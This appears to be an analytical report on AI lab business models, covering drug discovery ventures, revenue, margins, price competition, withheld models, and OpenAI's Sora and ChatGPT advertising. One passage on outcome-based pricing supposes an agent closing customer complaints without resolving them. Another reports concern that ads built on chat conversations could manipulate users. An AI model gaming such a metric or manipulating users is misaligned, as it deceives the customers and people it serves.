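In 2021, the year DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs to design drugs with AI. DeepMind and Isomorphic described the next version, AlphaFold 3, in May 2024. It was less freely available than AlphaFold 2, and it can predict how a protein fits together with DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs.

At first DeepMind did not release the code. Scientists could use a free website for noncommercial research, but it limited daily use and offered only a short list of small molecules. Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's science work, told *Nature* that the company had to balance scientific access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery commercially. After hundreds of scientists objected, DeepMind released the code in November 2024, but it still barred commercial use and shared the trained parameters only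 with academics who applied for them.

The restrictions did not protect Isomorphic for long. That same month, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a model nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3 that companies could use for free. Its release ended DeepMind's lead over free competitors after about six months.

Isomorphic has since built a drug design engine, IsoDDE, that it keeps to itself. The engine estimates how tightly a molecule will bind to its target, which helps chemists choose which candidates to make and test (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026).

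The company earns money by designing molecules for drug makers. In January 2024 it signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis for $82.5 million up front, up to about $2.9 billion more if the projects reach certain goals, and royalties on any drugs.

For now, investors cover most of the cost. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on November 17 that it had raised $5 billion in a round led by the investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, with more money from Alphabet. It had raised $2.1 billion six months earlier, and its three announced rounds total $7.7 billion. Isomorphic reported good laboratory results in cancer and immune diseases but had not yet begun a trial in people. Its investors are paying for research many years before they can know whether it worked, because they expect to own part of a drug that they can sell at a high price.

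### Anthropic's drug programs

Anthropic started by selling tools to drug companies and now develops its own drugs. It released a version of Claude for the life sciences in October 2025, and in April 2026 it bought Coefficient Bio, a startup with fewer than 10 employees, for around $400 million, according to BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch*. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) reported that the startup was eight months old and that Anthropic wanted its expertise in running drug programs, such as choosing targets. Anthropic has also opened laboratories for its own biology experiments.

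In July Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, Cody Tranbarger's one-man company. Tranbarger had used Claude to coordinate contracts and experiments at 11 outside laboratories. According to 龙, in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, he took a treatment for a rare childhood form of muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, from an idea to a test in mice in under 18 months, with encouraging early results. He now works at Anthropic, which expects to be ready for human trials no earlier than the end of 2028.

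Anthropic says it chose diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, and that doing the work itself will help it build better models. Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, quotes the company as saying that the best way to find the bottlenecks is to take part in real drug programs. If so, even a program that produces no drug could be useful to Anthropic.

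A drug for a rare disease can be very profitable. Sarepta Therapeutics introduced Elevidys, a gene therapy for the most common childhood form of muscular dystrophy, at a list price of $3.2 million per patient. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* describes drug discovery as part of Anthropic's plan to show new shareholders that it can grow and make a profit.

So far the measured gains are in the early stages of drug development and in paperwork. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 targets, which is only a first step toward a drug. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%.

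Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes work with six partners, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. At Enveda, another partner, Claude checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. It found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and 7 they had missed, and cut their time from over 25 hours to under 3. At a third partner, Generate Biomedicines, scientists used Claude to redesign part of a cancer treatment that alters a patient's immune cells. In laboratory tests, one design led the cells to make about ten times as many of the receptors that recognize a tumor.

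### OpenAI's proposal to share in customers' discoveries

If a drug company makes a discovery with a lab's model, the lab normally earns only the price of the tokens. In January 2026, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested changing this. She wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that as AI moved into fields like drug discovery, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created." IP is intellectual property, such as patents. The Information reported that at the World Economic Forum in Davos, she gave the example of OpenAI taking a license to a drug that a customer had discovered with its technology.

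Some readers took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of whatever its users discovered. Kevin Weil, who worked on science at OpenAI, replied that Friar was referring to interest from large organizations. He said OpenAI was not doing this yet, and that any future deal would be a special agreement with a company and would not affect individual users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*.

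On February 3 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI could cover a drug company's AI costs and "get some royalty" on the resulting discoveries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He too said that no such partnerships existed.

The next day Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, compared the idea to offering Stephen King a free copy of Microsoft Word in return for a share of his next book. He argues that the main constraint on medicine is trials, which are scarce and expensive, not finding candidate drugs. Drugs designed with AI tend to do better in the first stage of trials, which tests safety, but are no more likely to win approval. A drug company therefore has little reason to give up a share of its sales for help with the easier problem of finding candidates.

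Isomorphic's agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis suggest that drug companies will pay royalties to an AI company that designs the molecule itself. A general model that any customer can rent is closer to a word processor, whose maker gets no royalties on a novel because the software didn't write it. The comparison is particularly apt when the customer could rent a similar model from a rival lab.

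Altman answered that OpenAI might act as an investor, because research with AI will need so much capital. Suppose a small biotech company needs $2 million of tokens to find a drug. The drug has an 8% chance of approval and, if approved, will bring in $5 billion in sales, all of it 15 years from now for simplicity. At a discount rate of 9%, the expected sales are worth about $110 million today, so a 1.8% royalty would be worth the same as the $2 million. A company short of cash might accept that. But OpenAI would pay for the computing now and wait 15 years for a small chance of income, so the deal would widen its funding gap for a long time.

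Patent law also complicates royalties. OpenAI's case for a royalty is strongest when its model did most of the inventing, but that is also when the patent is most likely to be invalid for lack of a human inventor.

As of early December 2026, there was no public report that OpenAI had signed a royalty deal of this kind. It has partnerships with Novo Nordisk and Moderna to use AI in their research, and in October it bought Orchestra Bio, whose software agents monitor studies and flag likely delays in drug development. It also owns a stake in at least one drug design company, Chai Discovery, which it backed in 2024. If Chai succeeds, OpenAI will share the profit as a shareholder, without claiming a customer's discovery.

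### Why mathematics is free and medicine is not

Labs can afford to give mathematics away because many results cost a few hundred dollars in computing once the lab has a strong model. A computer can check a proof within hours or days, and the lab can publicize it at once. If OpenAI had tried to sell its 722 manuscripts, it would probably have earned very little and lost most of the publicity.

A drug costs far more and takes far longer. Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan said at an Anthropic event that a finished candidate takes about twelve years to reach approval, The Decoder reported. He thought AI could cut this to seven or eight years and double the success rate from 8% to 16%. That is well short of Anthropic's hope of making the whole process ten times faster, because tests in animals and people would still take almost as long.

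Such gains would still make drugs a much better investment. At a discount rate of 9%, a drug that would earn its maker $1 billion on the day it is approved is worth $28 million today if it has an 8% chance of success and a twelve-year wait. With a 16% chance and an eight-year wait, it is worth $80 million.

Clinical trials are slow and costly, but they also hold back imitators, which is part of why a company can charge for a drug. A lab that wants this protection has to pay for trials or find a partner who will, and the partner will want much of the profit.

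But medicine also depends on drug targets, which are as hard to charge for as theorems. Narasimhan said the biggest challenge is still working out whether a target is the right one for a disease. A lab that could do this reliably could help every drug company, but it would have a reason to keep the answers secret and develop the few drugs it could afford to test.

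## What do AI labs sell, and will competition erase the profit?

AI labs earn most of their money from selling access to their models and very little from discoveries. The further above cost they can keep their prices, the more research that income can pay for.

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts, because it wants to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26, and a November 2 amendment added third-quarter results. OpenAI is still private and has put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI's figures come from what it has told investors and the press.

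### Where the revenue comes from

Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of its revenue came from usage fees and 21% from subscriptions, according to Sacra's investment research profile, *Anthropic*. Usage fees mostly depend on the number of tokens. An agent that repairs a program may call the model dozens of times to read files, edit them and run tests, so a customer's bill can grow quickly without any new users.

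Most of the revenue comes from large customers. About 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each over twelve months and provided 74% of revenue, while about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Programming is the best-known use. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue in February 2026, and an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called it the biggest driver of the company's growth. The $2.5 billion was about an eighth of Anthropic's annualized first-quarter revenue. Coding brought in more than Claude Code alone, since other companies also build programming tools on Claude and pay Anthropic by the token.

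OpenAI depends more on individuals. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, and its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that businesses and consumers each provided about half. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports that business revenue had doubled since the second quarter, while consumer revenue grew by 20%. Nearly 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users paid for it. Advertising was still a small part of revenue.

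Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue totals are not quite comparable. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026).

These customers pay for access to a model or for finished work. The accounting firm PwC, an Anthropic customer, reported cutting an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. The faster process is worth paying for even if Claude never proves a theorem. Anthropic also sells tools to scientists, but Sacra notes that the company has not disclosed any commercially significant revenue from scientific research.

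*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, divides the AI market into sales to businesses, consumers and governments, and the labs' own internal use. CNAS expects businesses and governments to buy more cautiously than consumers and to care more about safety and security. Consumers often can't judge a model's risks, and some of those risks fall on other people. Internal use is the hardest for outsiders to monitor.

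### Operating results and commitments

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth since second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | about $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Operating result including stock pay | $0.6 billion loss | $13.5 billion loss |

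The adjusted results leave out the shares the companies give their employees. For OpenAI, these were worth $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Anthropic's adjusted result also leaves out about $2 billion that the company set aside to match employees' charitable donations.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company blames its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing power bought on short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, and most of it is an accounting charge. The charge arose because Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did.

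To get cheaper capacity, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It must pay $69.8 billion of this in the twelve months after September 30, which is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it can pay for a while even if sales are lower than expected.

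Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Customers had committed to $13.8 billion in revenue that Anthropic had not yet earned. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in major infrastructure contracts that it disclosed in October. A fall in token prices would reduce Anthropic's income but not those bills.

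The size of OpenAI's commitments is harder to establish. In November 2025, Sam Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and the total may have changed since.

### How competition lowers prices

Suppose two labs sell equally good models at $10 per million tokens, and each spends $2 to serve that many. Customers buy a billion of these million-token units a year, split evenly between the labs. Each lab then has 500 million × $8, or $4 billion, a year to put toward training and research.

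1. The first lab cuts its price to $9. Customers see no difference between the models, so they all switch to the cheaper one. The first lab now earns 1 billion × $7, or $7 billion, and its rival earns nothing.
2. The rival cuts its price to $8, wins all the customers and earns $6 billion.
3. The cuts continue until the price is close to $2. A lab that charged less would lose money on every sale, and one that charged more would have no customers.

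At $2, neither lab has anything left to pay for training. They keep selling because they have already spent the training money, and even a cent above marginal cost is better than no sale. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because two competitors are enough to eliminate the profit.

*Up the Stack* (Narayanan and Kapur) argues that AI models meet the conditions for competition to erase profit unusually well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend similar amounts to train models of similar quality, and public benchmarks make it easy to see how close the models are. A lab can serve customers anywhere and change its prices at any time. Routing software lets a customer send the same request to a different company's model.

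The example also assumes each lab has enough chips to serve everyone. If the first lab could supply only 550 million units, cutting its price to $9 would earn it 550 million × $7, or $3.85 billion, which is less than the $4 billion it earned before. A shortage of chips therefore discourages price cuts. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to end, but they note that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the shortage to keep margins high.

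### The limit set by open-weight models

Even if the leading labs stopped undercutting one another, open-weight models would limit what the labs could charge. Any company with suitable chips can offer an open-weight model without paying to train it, and competition among these companies keeps the price close to the cost of running the model.

*Three theses on AI value capture*, by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, compares MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that cost $1.15 per million output tokens, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $25. A customer will pay at most the price of the open model plus whatever the better model's improvement is worth to them.

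Suppose a company uses a million tokens to process a batch of invoices. The open model costs it $1.15, plus $10 of staff time to fix errors. If Opus made no errors, it would be worth up to $11.15 to the company, so the company would choose the open model over Opus at $25. But a bank looking for a dangerous flaw in its software might pay $25, or even $2,500, if the open model would miss the flaw.

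Open models restrain prices more the closer they are to the best closed ones. Some are good enough to build on. The coding company Cursor based its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. American hosts offer the newer Kimi K3 on servers in the United States, for customers who don't want to send their data to China.

But the gap may be growing. Someone who co-wrote a proposal cited in Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay replied to them that Chinese open models seem to be falling further behind, and that their makers' test results look inflated. He pointed to a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CNAS considers it very uncertain how much of the market will settle for "good enough" AI.

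### What has happened to prices

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, the cheapest model that did as well as GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of matching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50.

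In a more recent comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol matched its GPT-6 Astra on a test of difficult software engineering tasks at about a fifth of the cost per task, according to 孙. OpenAI released Astra on September 4, 2026 and Sol on September 30. This is only one test, and OpenAI ran it, but it suggests that a lab's newest model can lose most of its price premium within a month, even without a competitor.

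The price of the best available model has not changed in the same way. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025 and $25 for Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Opus 5.5 costs $20, but the stronger Fable 5.1 costs $50. OpenAI charges $50 for GPT-6 Astra, five times what it charged for GPT-5 in August 2025. A better model may need fewer tokens or attempts to finish a job, so the cost of the job may have risen less than the price of a token.

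Labs also ration their models. A Claude Pro subscription costs $20 a month but has a usage limit, and people who need more can pay for extra usage or move to a $100 or $200 plan. Lowering the limit has the same effect on a heavy user as raising the price. Anthropic's self-service plan for larger companies charges $20 a month per person, plus a per-token charge for all usage. Narayanan and Kapur link the "token scarcity" of 2026 to the rush to adopt AI agents, some of it wasteful, as when companies ranked employees by token use.

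By summer, some customers had begun to resist. A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Spending by the heaviest AI users peaked in July, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), which used data from Ramp, a company that handles payments for more than 85,000 American businesses. By the time Anthropic reported its third-quarter revenue, an index of what customers pay for its tokens had fallen to a record low, and total AI spending in Ramp's data was flat at best even though usage was still growing (赵, *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*).

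Anthropic estimates that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Customers would probably have used the models less at the old prices, which would make the true loss smaller.

### The case that the profit will disappear

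Narayanan and Kapur compare AI with railroads, electricity, telecommunications and airlines. In each of these industries, companies spent heavily on capacity, but most of the benefit went to others. During the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s, capacity grew so fast that prices collapsed and investors lost roughly $2 trillion. Airlines typically keep 2% to 4% of their revenue as profit.

Such margins would be too thin to repay the investment in AI. Narayanan and Kapur start from an estimate that companies will spend $4 trillion to $8 trillion on AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover $4 trillion in five years, the industry would need $800 billion of profit a year. At a 5% margin, that would require $16 trillion in annual revenue. Recovering $8 trillion would require $32 trillion a year, about a quarter of the world's GDP.

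The comparison with older industries is disputable. Their Princeton colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation, more than competition, limited what railroads and utilities earned. If he is right, the history of those industries is a poor guide to what will happen to labs whose prices no one regulates.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the profit will go to the labs' suppliers and to the companies that help organizations use AI. A few suppliers control the production of advanced chips and memory, so they can charge high prices. Most organizations are held back by the work of redesigning jobs, getting legal approval and organizing their data, and they will pay companies that know how to do it. A tax office that uses AI to find fraud, for example, still has to justify each decision and hear appeals, so a slightly better model helps it only a little.

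They add that a lab can't stop training and enjoy its profits, because its rivals would catch up. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a leading model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, a lab that spends $1 billion on training this year would have to spend almost $14 billion in three years.

### The case that labs can keep it

Narayanan and Kapur's argument applies to selling raw access to models. They expect labs to survive by selling products that customers find hard to leave.

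A company that has used an AI assistant for a year has given it documents, instructions and a history of past work, and would have to rebuild much of this elsewhere. Staff get used to one product and may forget how to do the work without it. Long contracts with minimum spending also discourage switching, and Anthropic already offers lower token prices to customers who sign them. Companies that sell business software have used similar methods to sustain gross margins of 75% or more for decades. (Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers.)

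The furthest step is to sell AI agents as "digital workers". Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first product from a major lab designed to work this way. An agent that has worked with every team in a company would have information that nobody has written down, which would make it very hard to replace. Labs could then set its price against what companies spend on staff, which is far more than they spend on software. Companies have good reason to refuse this unless they can take that information with them when they switch providers.

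Labs could also charge for results, such as each customer complaint an agent resolves. But this gives the lab a reason to close complaints without resolving them, and the customer a reason to combine several complaints into one. The labs do not yet understand their customers' businesses well enough to prevent this.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that labs can lock customers in, mainly because companies keep control of their own data. The labs also compete with Microsoft and Google, which can add AI to office software that companies already buy.

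So far, customers seem committed to using AI but less so to any one lab. Existing customers spent about nine times as much with Anthropic as they had a year earlier. But companies often use both Claude and OpenAI's models, and move work between them when a new release changes which is better. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to disappointing versions of Opus and the strength of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the same quarter, which The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes to demand for OpenAI's newer models and business products.

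### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Competition would stop threatening profit if one lab ended up serving the whole market. In a natural monopoly, one company can supply everyone more cheaply than two or more could. AI seems to fit this definition, because a second lab has to pay for its own training before it can serve anyone.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the very high cost of building the best model first does not protect a company from competition. Another company can match that model about six months later for a fraction of the cost, because methods improve and each gain in ability at the frontier takes far more computing than the last. These followers often give their models away.

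Some scholars also expect a snowball effect, in which the lab with the most users collects the most data and so builds the best model. Goldstein and Salib reply that this effect mattered more before late 2024. Labs now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers. Progress depends on the quality of those problems, which a lab can write without a large user base.

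Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which labs have enormous revenues, very thin margins and no monopoly power. That would be good for customers, but it raises the same problem as Romer's disk drive example. If followers can copy the leader within six months, the leader has only six months to recover the cost of training. For this reason, they accept that some market power may be useful, and they warn that regulating prices now could slow innovation.

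### What the margins show so far

Prices have not fallen to marginal cost, at least at Anthropic. According to Kahn, serving customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion. Customers paid nearly seven times the cost of running the models for them. Anthropic's own markup is smaller, because the revenue includes the share that cloud partners keep.

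Most of the difference goes on developing new models and on staff. This spending produces discoveries, so the markup on ordinary business use now helps pay for them, even though the customers aren't buying them.

The markup may be shrinking. Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its total spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% over the same period. The company attributes this mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, a supply problem that new data centers could solve. But at a 15% margin, a 15% fall in average prices with no increase in usage would eliminate the adjusted profit.

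OpenAI's results are harder to interpret. It spends more than two dollars for every dollar it earns, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites a judgment that it is still far from profitable. But as a share of revenue, its adjusted loss fell from 150% to 109% in one quarter, even though it was cutting prices. The published totals don't separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI loses money on a typical answer or makes money and spends it on new models.

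### Keeping the best models

If labs can't charge enough for access to their best models, they could keep those models for themselves and sell what the models produce. Narayanan and Kapur cite a milder prediction from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects labs to protect more profitable products by letting sales of raw access decline.

Suppose a law firm charges $300 to review a contract, and a model can do the review with $5 of tokens that cost the lab $1 to serve. The lab makes $4 if it sells the tokens, but it could make far more by selling the review for $200, even after paying lawyers to check the work. That higher profit lasts only while other companies lack a comparable model. Once a rival sells access to one, any startup can offer the same review for $150, and the price starts to fall again.

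The lab may also lose customers. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. Anthropic gains a new business but loses some of its existing token sales. Other software companies may hesitate to build on a model whose maker could compete with them.

Labs already withhold some models, usually citing reasons other than commercial advantage. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model was skilled at finding security flaws. It now offers Mythos 5.1 to approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and sells everyone else Fable 5.1, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Keeping a model private also slows rivals, who could otherwise study it or train on its answers, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether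 a lab is acting out of caution or self-interest.

The strongest commercial reason to hold a model back would be that it can help build its successor. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", or use AI to improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails. A lab that did this first might gain a lead that competitors couldn't close in six months, and could then set its own prices. Narayanan and Kapur consider such a lead highly implausible.

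For now, the labs' bills limit how much computing power they can reserve for private models. A chip brings in no money from customers while it runs a private model, and Anthropic must pay almost $70 billion by the end of September 2027.

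## Are labs turning to advertising and entertainment for money?

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora, an iPhone app for making short AI videos and scrolling through other people's. Sam Altman had been saying that AI able to help treat cancer might take $7 trillion of investment and 10 gigawatts of power, according to Mezha's *Sam Altman explained OpenAI's need for investment*. Critics asked why his company was now competing with TikTok. Altman replied on X that "we do mostly need the capital for build AI that can do science", and that he also hoped to "make some money given all that compute need". Griffin quotes the post in *Our AI leaders promised us cures for diseases and even computer gods*.

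Altman suggested that entertainment would help fund research that can't cover its own costs, but Sora lost money until OpenAI closed it. Advertising in ChatGPT has done better, but it is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue.

### Sora

Sora recommended videos based on what each user had already engaged with, as did Vibes, a feed of AI videos that Meta had launched a week earlier. OpenAI said that "doomscrolling, addiction, isolation" were among its main concerns. O'Brien (2025) reported in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’* that the company promised to poll users on their wellbeing and to favor posts from friends over posts from strangers.

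OpenAI's Sora app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Videos also take far more computing than text. Forbes estimated that OpenAI spent $15 million a day making them, which an executive called "completely unsustainable", according to Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026). PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI's Juvenile Culture* puts Sora's total earnings at $1.4 million, enough to pay for a little over two hours at Forbes' rate, though the daily cost probably fell as people lost interest.

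OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it would close Sora. This also ended a deal in which Disney was to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Disney had not yet paid anything.

OpenAI cited growing demand for computing when it announced the Sora app's shutdown, and said the Sora team would keep working on simulating the physical world for robotics, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*. Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the company wanted the computing power for coding and business products. It also quotes a memo in which Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, warned staff about "distracting side quests". Industry sources cited in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) said Sora had also fallen behind competing video models.

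Tangermann says OpenAI closed Sora because it needed the chips, not because of the size of the bills. But when chips are scarce, the two reasons are hard to separate. If a rack of chips could earn $1,000 a day running coding agents, and OpenAI uses it for videos that bring in $10 a day, it gives up $990 a day. The need for money, which Altman had cited as a reason to launch Sora, was therefore also a good reason to close it.

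### Adult content

Two weeks after releasing Sora, Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for age-verified adults. When people objected, he said OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). An analyst told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI was operating "somewhat like a social media company", despite what it told investors about building artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks.

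OpenAI delayed the "adult mode" twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, the same week it closed Sora. Staff, advisers and investors had objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Critics worried that users would form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot and that children would get past the age checks. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do, as Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported. It also said it was focusing on other products.

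OpenAI never sold the feature, so we can't tell how much money it gave up. But some investors, the people most likely to want revenue, thought this revenue was not worth the risk.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024 Altman called advertising a "last resort". On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free tier and its cheapest paid plan, Go, which costs $8 a month. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, defended the decision at Davos a few days later, saying OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026).

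The test began in February with a few brands that each had to commit at least $200,000. In May OpenAI introduced a tool that lets businesses buy and manage ads themselves, as Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported. By October the ads were running in 83 countries, and the number of advertisers had risen from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

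Ad revenue has also grown quickly. In March, it was $100 million annualized (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on August 31 that the figure had reached $1 billion. In early December, Friar said it had risen from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The last figure may not hold, because Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year.

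| 2026 | Annualized ad revenue | Share of OpenAI's annualized revenue | Ad revenue per weekly user, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August | $1 billion | about 2.5% | about $1.00 |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | about 4% | about $1.70 |
| After Cyber Monday | $3 billion | about 6% | about $2.50 |

The shares are based on total annualized revenue of $40 billion in August and $50 billion in November. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected a widely repeated total of about $70 billion. Using that figure would understate advertising's share.

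Even $2.50 a year is only about 5 cents a week. Suppose a typical answer has the model read 2,000 tokens and write 500. At OpenAI's list price for its small model GPT-5.6 Luna, that answer costs a tenth of a cent, so 5 cents would pay for about 50 answers. Ads could plausibly cover the cost of someone who asks a few short questions a day, but would not cover the cost of someone who makes images or uses a more expensive model, and they leave little for research. At the Cyber Monday pace, a quarter's ad revenue would be about $750 million, or 7% of OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter.

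OpenAI first charged $60 for every thousand times a ChatGPT ad appeared, but ten weeks later the price had fallen to $25, according to *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026). Some decline was likely once OpenAI let in smaller advertisers. But MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that in late August several advertising agencies also said on LinkedIn that the ads were not performing. OpenAI cited an online shop that had made three times what it spent on ads. In most campaigns by then, advertisers paid for clicks or used bidding aimed at results such as purchases.

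OpenAI's target was $2.5 billion in ad revenue by the end of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. Its ad sales have reached that annual pace, at least briefly, but it won't receive that much during the year. The total for 2026 will be a little under $1 billion if sales rose steadily between the published figures and stay at the Cyber Monday pace through December.

OpenAI's target for 2030 is $100 billion in advertising revenue. Google took about fourteen years to go from $3 billion of advertising a year to more than $100 billion, and Facebook took about ten, while OpenAI would have four. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, thinks OpenAI is hoping to repeat their success, but he doesn't think it is in the same position.

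$100 billion would be $83 for each of OpenAI's current 1.2 billion weekly users. Meta earned about $55 from advertising for each of its daily users in 2025. At $25 per thousand views, OpenAI would have to show every weekly user about nine ads a day, compared with about two a week at the Cyber Monday pace. It could also find more users or charge more per ad, for instance by showing that its ads lead to more purchases. An advertising business of that size would give OpenAI a much stronger reason to keep people in the app than its present one does.

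### Zoë Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models, resigned the week the ads began. She explained why in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit" (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads*, 2026).

Hitzig objects that advertising based on people's conversations with ChatGPT could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. People have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, partly because they believed it had no hidden motive. She does not think advertising is wrong in itself, and she accepts that AI is expensive and that ads can keep it available to people who can't pay.

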